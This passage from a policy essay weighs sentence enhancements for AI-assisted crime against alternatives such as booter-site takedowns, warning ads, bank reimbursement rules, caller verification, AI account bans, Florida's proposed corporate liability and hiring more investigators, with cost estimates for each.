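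An enhancement written for adults could still affect teenagers tried in adult court, where prosecutors in some states can send them. The threat of extra years would then make a plea offer in juvenile court harder to refuse. Legislators could avoid this by excluding anyone who was under 18 at the time of the offence. The sentence for the offence itself would still account for the harm to the girl in the picture.

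### Would safeguards make it fairer?

Written charging policies have a disappointing record. In 2003 the US attorney general ordered federal prosecutors to charge the most serious offence they could readily prove, which should have left them almost no discretion. That policy was still in force when Rehavi and Starr found the gap in mandatory-minimum charges, though they note that it lacked special supervision and may have been unenforceable.

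Another federal memo was supposed to spare some drug defendants a mandatory minimum. A study summarized in the American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) found no evidence that the memo changed sentencing disparities. Many eligible defendants were already getting shorter sentences through exceptions in the law, and the memo did not change the sentencing guidelines. A policy on AI enhancements might do better if a supervisor had to approve each one and record the reason, but these studies didn't test that.

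A law that applied only when AI made the crime more harmful would give prosecutors fewer people to choose from. California has similarly narrowed its gang enhancements, which can add two to ten years to a sentence or turn a fixed term into a life sentence. *Trends in California's Application of Gang Enhancements* (Sloan, Lacoe and Yang, 2026) reports that since 2022 the state has defined a criminal gang more narrowly and let defendants request a separate trial on the enhancement. Georgia's senators put a similar second stage into their AI bill but later removed it.

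A stricter standard of proof also seems to help. After the Supreme Court's *Alleyne* decision in 2013, prosecutors had to be ready to prove to a jury any drug amount that triggered a mandatory minimum. In the prosecutors' files that Tuttle studied, the share of crack-cocaine cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–13 to 6.8 percent in 2014–16, so the practice became less common but continued. An AI enhancement that prosecutors must prove to a jury would probably be harder to misuse than a guideline increase.

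Legislators could also let judges remove the enhancement. Since 2018, California judges have been able to strike or shorten five gun enhancements that used to be mandatory. These five make up about 90 percent of the gun enhancements in prison sentences. The California Policy Lab's *The Use of Gun Enhancements in California* reports that they added an average of 12.1 years before the change and 10.3 years afterwards. By 2025, Black and Hispanic people did not receive longer add-ons than white people, on average.

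However, the racial gap in length began to close only in 2020, so the pandemic may have contributed. The California Policy Lab could not isolate the law's effect. The racial mix of people who received gun enhancements stayed much the same. Between 2014 and 2025, 7.3 percent of Black people entering prison had one, compared with 2.4 percent of white people. Some of this difference must reflect the crimes they committed, but giving judges more power evidently did not remove it.

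A 2021 California law goes further by directing judges to presume that they should dismiss an enhancement if, for example, it would have a discriminatory racial impact or the defendant was a juvenile at the time of the offence. An AI law could add trivial use of AI to a similar list of circumstances.

Judges can be biased too. Tuttle cites two studies in which racial disparities in federal sentence length grew after judges gained more discretion, mainly where mandatory minimums applied. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), an advocacy fact sheet, argues that restricting judges is the greater danger because it gives prosecutors control over sentences. The argument is persuasive for an AI enhancement, because a judge would have to strike it in open court, while a prosecutor can threaten in private to seek it.

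Nobody could detect unequal charging without data, though publishing data would not prevent it. The Stanford Computational Policy Lab (2019) noted that researchers know little about how courts impose enhancements in general, partly because suitable data are hard to get. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge racial bias in charging and sentencing, but PPIC's *Unpacking California's Racial Justice Act* warns that claims based on data may need more detailed records that link the stages of a case. Even the federal prosecutors' files that Tuttle used don't record the defendant's race.

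The most important records on an AI enhancement would be of cases where prosecutors could have used it but didn't. A list of enhanced sentences would leave out people who escaped the extra time, including those who pleaded guilty to avoid it. Prosecutors would need to record whether they had evidence of AI use, whether they filed the enhancement, and what happened to it in any plea deal.

Even with good records, researchers may need years to detect uneven charging. Suppose prosecutors file the enhancement against 20 percent of eligible white defendants and 25 percent of eligible Black defendants. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Federal courts sentence more people than that for fraud and theft every year, but a county with 100 eligible defendants a year, split evenly between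 the two groups, would need about 22 years.

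## What would deter AI misuse more than longer sentences?

Making crimes fail or offenders easier to catch probably reduces AI misuse more than longer sentences do, but few such measures have good evidence. The best evidence comes from websites that sell cyberattacks. Police takedowns of these sites cut attacks by roughly 20 to 40 percent for a few weeks, while news of criminals' sentences had no consistent effect. The evidence on identity checks and account bans mostly covers activity rather than results. Hiring more investigators is a better use of money than lengthening sentences only if offenders respond considerably more to the risk of getting caught than to the length of the sentence.

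### Attacks for hire

Customers typically pay $10 to $20 a month for a "booter", a website that floods a target they choose with traffic until it goes offline. Many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like many people who misuse AI, they need little skill because someone else supplies the tool. Researchers can also count the attacks directly, which is rare in the study of crime, instead of relying on victims to report them.

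In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy servers to count attacks by booters, which had enlisted the servers without realising they were decoys. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, and matched those periods to events in the news.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
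|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Two of the five drops followed news of a sentence, but neither offender went to prison. The vDOS defendant received a suspended term, and the Mirai defendant got six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. In April 2017 a British court gave the 19-year-old who ran Titaniumstresser 24 months in custody, and no significant drop followed. Collier and colleagues concluded that news of sentencing had no consistent effect.

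Their method makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for an effect, because they found the drops first and then looked for explanations. The differences between countries make the takedown results more convincing. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

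The longest drop followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, who then closed the section where booters advertised. The closure required neither a seizure nor a new law. Police in 13 countries also arrested 34 booter users that December, which may have prolonged the effect.

### How quickly the sites came back

Seized services can return almost immediately. After the December 2018 operation, one booter moved to an address registered in advance. Within three days it was among the world's million most popular websites, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

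*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Of these, 23 never came back. The rest returned, typically within a day, but attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered within about six weeks as new services appeared. Some of the drop may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

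A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no significant effect on attacks, and every seized booter returned. The operators who had stayed in business after the first wave were probably the most committed.

A 30 percent drop that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5 percent of a year's attacks. That is not far from the 2.5 percent that a two-level sentence increase would prevent if offenders responded as Abrams estimated gun robbers do. But gun robbers are far more likely to face charges than online offenders, so the 2.5 percent estimate is probably too high for online attacks.

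Takedowns may also have made the business less attractive. Vu and colleagues found that forum users had become more worried about arrest and no longer widely believed that booters were legal. One operator wrote that his illegal income had become too risky, and others tried to sell their code.

Police could use the same approach against websites that sell scam kits or voice clones to criminals. But police can't seize a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use legally, or recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

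The campaign against booters has continued to grow. In April 2026 an international operation targeted 75,000 users, using seized data on more than three million accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). These figures measure police activity, not how many attacks the operation prevented.

### Warnings aimed at likely offenders

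From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets grew about 60 percent as fast as attacks on American ones, with both indexed to 100 in June 2016. During the campaign, growth stopped in Britain and sped up in the United States. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

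Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked because many newcomers believed that booting was harmless and practically legal. They doubt that the effect was ordinary deterrence. If they are right, the lesson applies only to some AI misuse. A teenager may not know that making a sexual deepfake of a classmate is a crime, but someone who clones a grandson's voice to steal $4,000 surely knows it is illegal.

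Later campaigns were less successful. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared six European countries that ran such advertisements with similar countries that did not. Five of the seven campaigns it evaluated had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30 percent during one in the Netherlands.

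Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may have been partly due to the home visits police were also making to suspected users during that period. Someone who gets a visit learns that the police know his name, which he can't learn from an advertisement. The comparison is also imprecise because the researchers knew which country the targets were in but not where the attackers lived. In data from one booter, about half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands.

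Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that advertisements about social consequences, such as spoiling a game for friends, drew more engagement than threats of punishment. But clicks on an advertisement are a poor substitute for counting crimes, because someone who clicks may still launch an attack.

AI companies could warn users at a better moment, when they ask for help with something that looks like a scam. To test whether this works, companies could show the warning to a random half of these users and compare how many in each group try again.

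### Stopping the money

A bank that blocks a payment reduces the scammer's income even if nobody identifies him. In the earlier example, the enhancement cost a domestic fraudster about $350 per offence. If he takes $4,000 from each victim, banks could impose the same cost by stopping about 9 percent of the payments. The enhancement's expected cost to the protected scam boss abroad was 70 cents, which banks could match by stopping one payment in 5,700.

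Britain has gone further than most countries in giving banks a reason to do this. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so banks now have more reason to look for the accounts scammers need to receive the money. Banks can also now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer, which gives a grandmother time to phone her grandson and check that the request really came from him.

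The early results are mixed. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, cases of this type of fraud fell 20 percent in 2024, to about 186,000, and losses fell 2 percent, to £451 million. The reimbursement duty applied only in the last 12 weeks of that year, so it can't explain most of the decline. In the first half of 2025, cases fell another 8 percent from a year earlier, but losses rose 12 percent. Perhaps banks stopped many small scams while criminals concentrated on richer victims.

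Reimbursement also has weaknesses as a way of preventing crime. A scammer keeps the money whether or not the bank compensates his victim, so he loses only if the bank blocks more payments to avoid the cost of compensation. Customers who expect compensation may become less careful. Because the duty to reimburse does not cover international transfers, criminals can try to persuade victims to send money abroad instead.

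### Checking who is calling

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. Requiring employees to confirm large payments by calling a number they already have could have prevented this. Families can similarly agree on a code word to verify callers. These checks don't require anyone to recognize a fake, so they should keep working as voice clones improve.

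Companies that sell voice cloning can also check whether speakers have agreed to have their voices cloned. In March 2025, the American group Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning products had no effective technical way to confirm consent. A product could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud. A scammer who had only a recording from social media could not easily do this.

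I know of no good study that measures how much fraud either type of check prevents. A bank could test callbacks by requiring them for a random sample of large payments and comparing losses. Checks on cloning products would be harder to evaluate, because someone turned away by one service can use another or run an open-weight model at home.

### Account bans

AI companies increasingly publish reports on the criminals they catch. In August 2025, Anthropic described banning a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules.

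An account ban takes effect immediately, works across borders and does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. How much it disrupts the offender depends on how easily he can open another account or switch to a different model. A scammer who has automated his whole operation around one company's software may lose weeks of work, while someone who uses a chatbot to polish his letters loses a few minutes.

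The companies' reports don't measure whether victims lost less money. A company can ban more users because misuse is increasing or because it is looking harder. More useful figures would include how many banned users return, how soon they return, and whether complaints about a scam fall after a ban. The booter research used similar measures.

Reports could also help catch offenders if companies pass account and payment details to the police. Without that, a ban may only prompt a scammer to hide his activity better.

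### Prosecuting the AI company

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. A company could be liable if it owned, distributed or controlled the system, including through practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Possible penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state.

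Perry (2026) reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that nobody had yet drafted the bill. Florida legislators can't consider it before March 2027 unless the state holds a special session (*Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, 2026).

In FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), Uthmeier argues that companies design, control and profit from chatbots, so they should answer for crimes the chatbots help people commit. His main example is the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, who had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busiest.

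Deterrence theory supports part of this argument. An AI company has lawyers who read new laws, money to lose and an address where a court can reach it, so it can expect to face consequences, like the bookkeeper in the earlier example. It can also change a safeguard for all its users at once, whereas a longer sentence must influence each offender separately. Florida has little to gain from longer sentences in some of these cases. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions a 135-year sentence for a man whose collection of child sexual abuse material included AI-generated images.

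The biggest gap in the proposal is that, as The Capitolist noted, Uthmeier's office did not specify what the company must have known or intended. If prosecutors have to prove that executives knew a feature was helping criminals and kept it anyway, the law would be fair but would rarely apply. If they only have to prove that the chatbot helped, a company could commit a crime despite taking every reasonable precaution. A company with 500 million users would then face 500 potential prosecutions even if only one user in a million got harmful help.

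Companies might respond by refusing many legitimate questions or reporting far more users to the police. Uthmeier thinks the Florida State chats should have triggered a warning to law enforcement. That seems reasonable for those chats in hindsight, but a general filter would have the same problem as a deepfake detector. If one user in 100,000 is planning violence, and the filter catches 90 percent of such users while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else, police would receive about 110 false reports for each real one. OpenAI said in April that it would balance safety with privacy and other civil liberties.

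The word "distributed" is also a problem because it could cover a website that hosts thousands of open-weight models, or a small business that adds someone else's chatbot to its app. Both may be unable to monitor what users do. If liability made the large American services much stricter, some criminals would move to models with weaker safeguards and no logs.

A narrower law could punish companies that ignore specific warnings or skip basic safety tests. It would target decisions that companies control, and investigators could find evidence of those decisions in internal records.

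### The same money spent on investigators

More investigators could help with the many British fraud cases that end with a suspect and a cooperative victim but too little evidence. Investigating many scams also requires help from police abroad, and countries that fully enforced the cybercrime treaty saw fewer attacks. It is still unclear whether hiring investigators would be a better use of money than longer sentences.

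Suppose courts send 2,000 people a year to prison for AI-assisted fraud, for 30 months each. Prosecutors prove AI use in half of these cases, which adds seven months to each sentence. These 1,000 people serve 583 extra years in total. A federal prison place cost about $44,000 a year in fiscal year 2023, so the time added to each year's sentences would eventually cost about $25.7 million.

If an investigator costs $200,000 a year, including support staff and equipment, that money would pay for 128 investigators. If each produced two additional convictions, they would raise the chance of a sentence by about 13 percent. The enhancement raises the average sentence by 11.7 percent, so hiring investigators seems slightly more effective.

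But the people they catch also go to prison, at $110,000 each for 30 months. Including this cost changes the result.

| Extra convictions per investigator per year | Total extra convictions for $25.7 million | Rise in the chance of a sentence | Certainty must matter this much more than severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 4.1% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 122 | 6.1% | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 171 | 8.6% | 1.4 times |

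The last column shows the point where both options deter equally. With two convictions per investigator, a 1 percent rise in the chance of a sentence would have to prevent about 1.9 times as much fraud as a 1 percent rise in its length. This example illustrates Becker's argument for severity.

In California, preventing a crime through police spending appeared to cost about one-ninth as much as preventing one through third-strike sentences. If the ratio for fraud were anywhere near that, spending on investigators would be a much better investment than longer sentences. However, third-strike sentences were extremely long, and nobody has measured the ratio for AI-assisted fraud.

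Shorter sentences for the additional offenders would also help, which fits Nagin's view of short prison terms. If each served six months instead of 30, the same money would pay for about 210 convictions instead of 122.

The enhancement appears to do better on confinement, because it adds 583 years in prison and the investigators add only about 305. But the investigators stop people who are still defrauding victims, whereas the enhancement applies to people who have already spent 30 months in prison and might not have gone back to fraud. Investigators can also freeze stolen money and shut down the accounts a group uses.

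### What enhancements can add

Legislators can pass an enhancement without hiring anyone, while new investigators need salaries and training immediately. In this example, the extra seven months would begin only after the original 30, so the state would pay almost nothing more for prison in the first two years. That delay helps a government that has no money now, but it also makes it easy to pass a law without budgeting for the eventual cost.

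Better policing also makes an enhancement more effective. If investigators doubled a fraudster's chance of being sentenced from 1 to 2 percent, the expected added sentence would rise from one day to two.

The threat of extra time may also persuade a defendant to testify against the people above him. Some booter cases show how valuable such cooperation can be. The three young men behind Mirai, software that hijacked devices to launch attacks, received probation and community service after helping investigators identify other suspects. An American who had allegedly helped run LizardStresser received only three months in prison after pleading guilty and cooperating.

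Prosecutors got that help without an AI enhancement, so existing sentences can already give defendants a strong reason to cooperate. Extra time would add most where the current penalty is too light to do that. Even then, a courier who collects cash may know his boss only by a foreign phone number. Prosecutors would gain more from someone who recruits the couriers or pays for the voice-cloning account, if he lives where they can arrest him.
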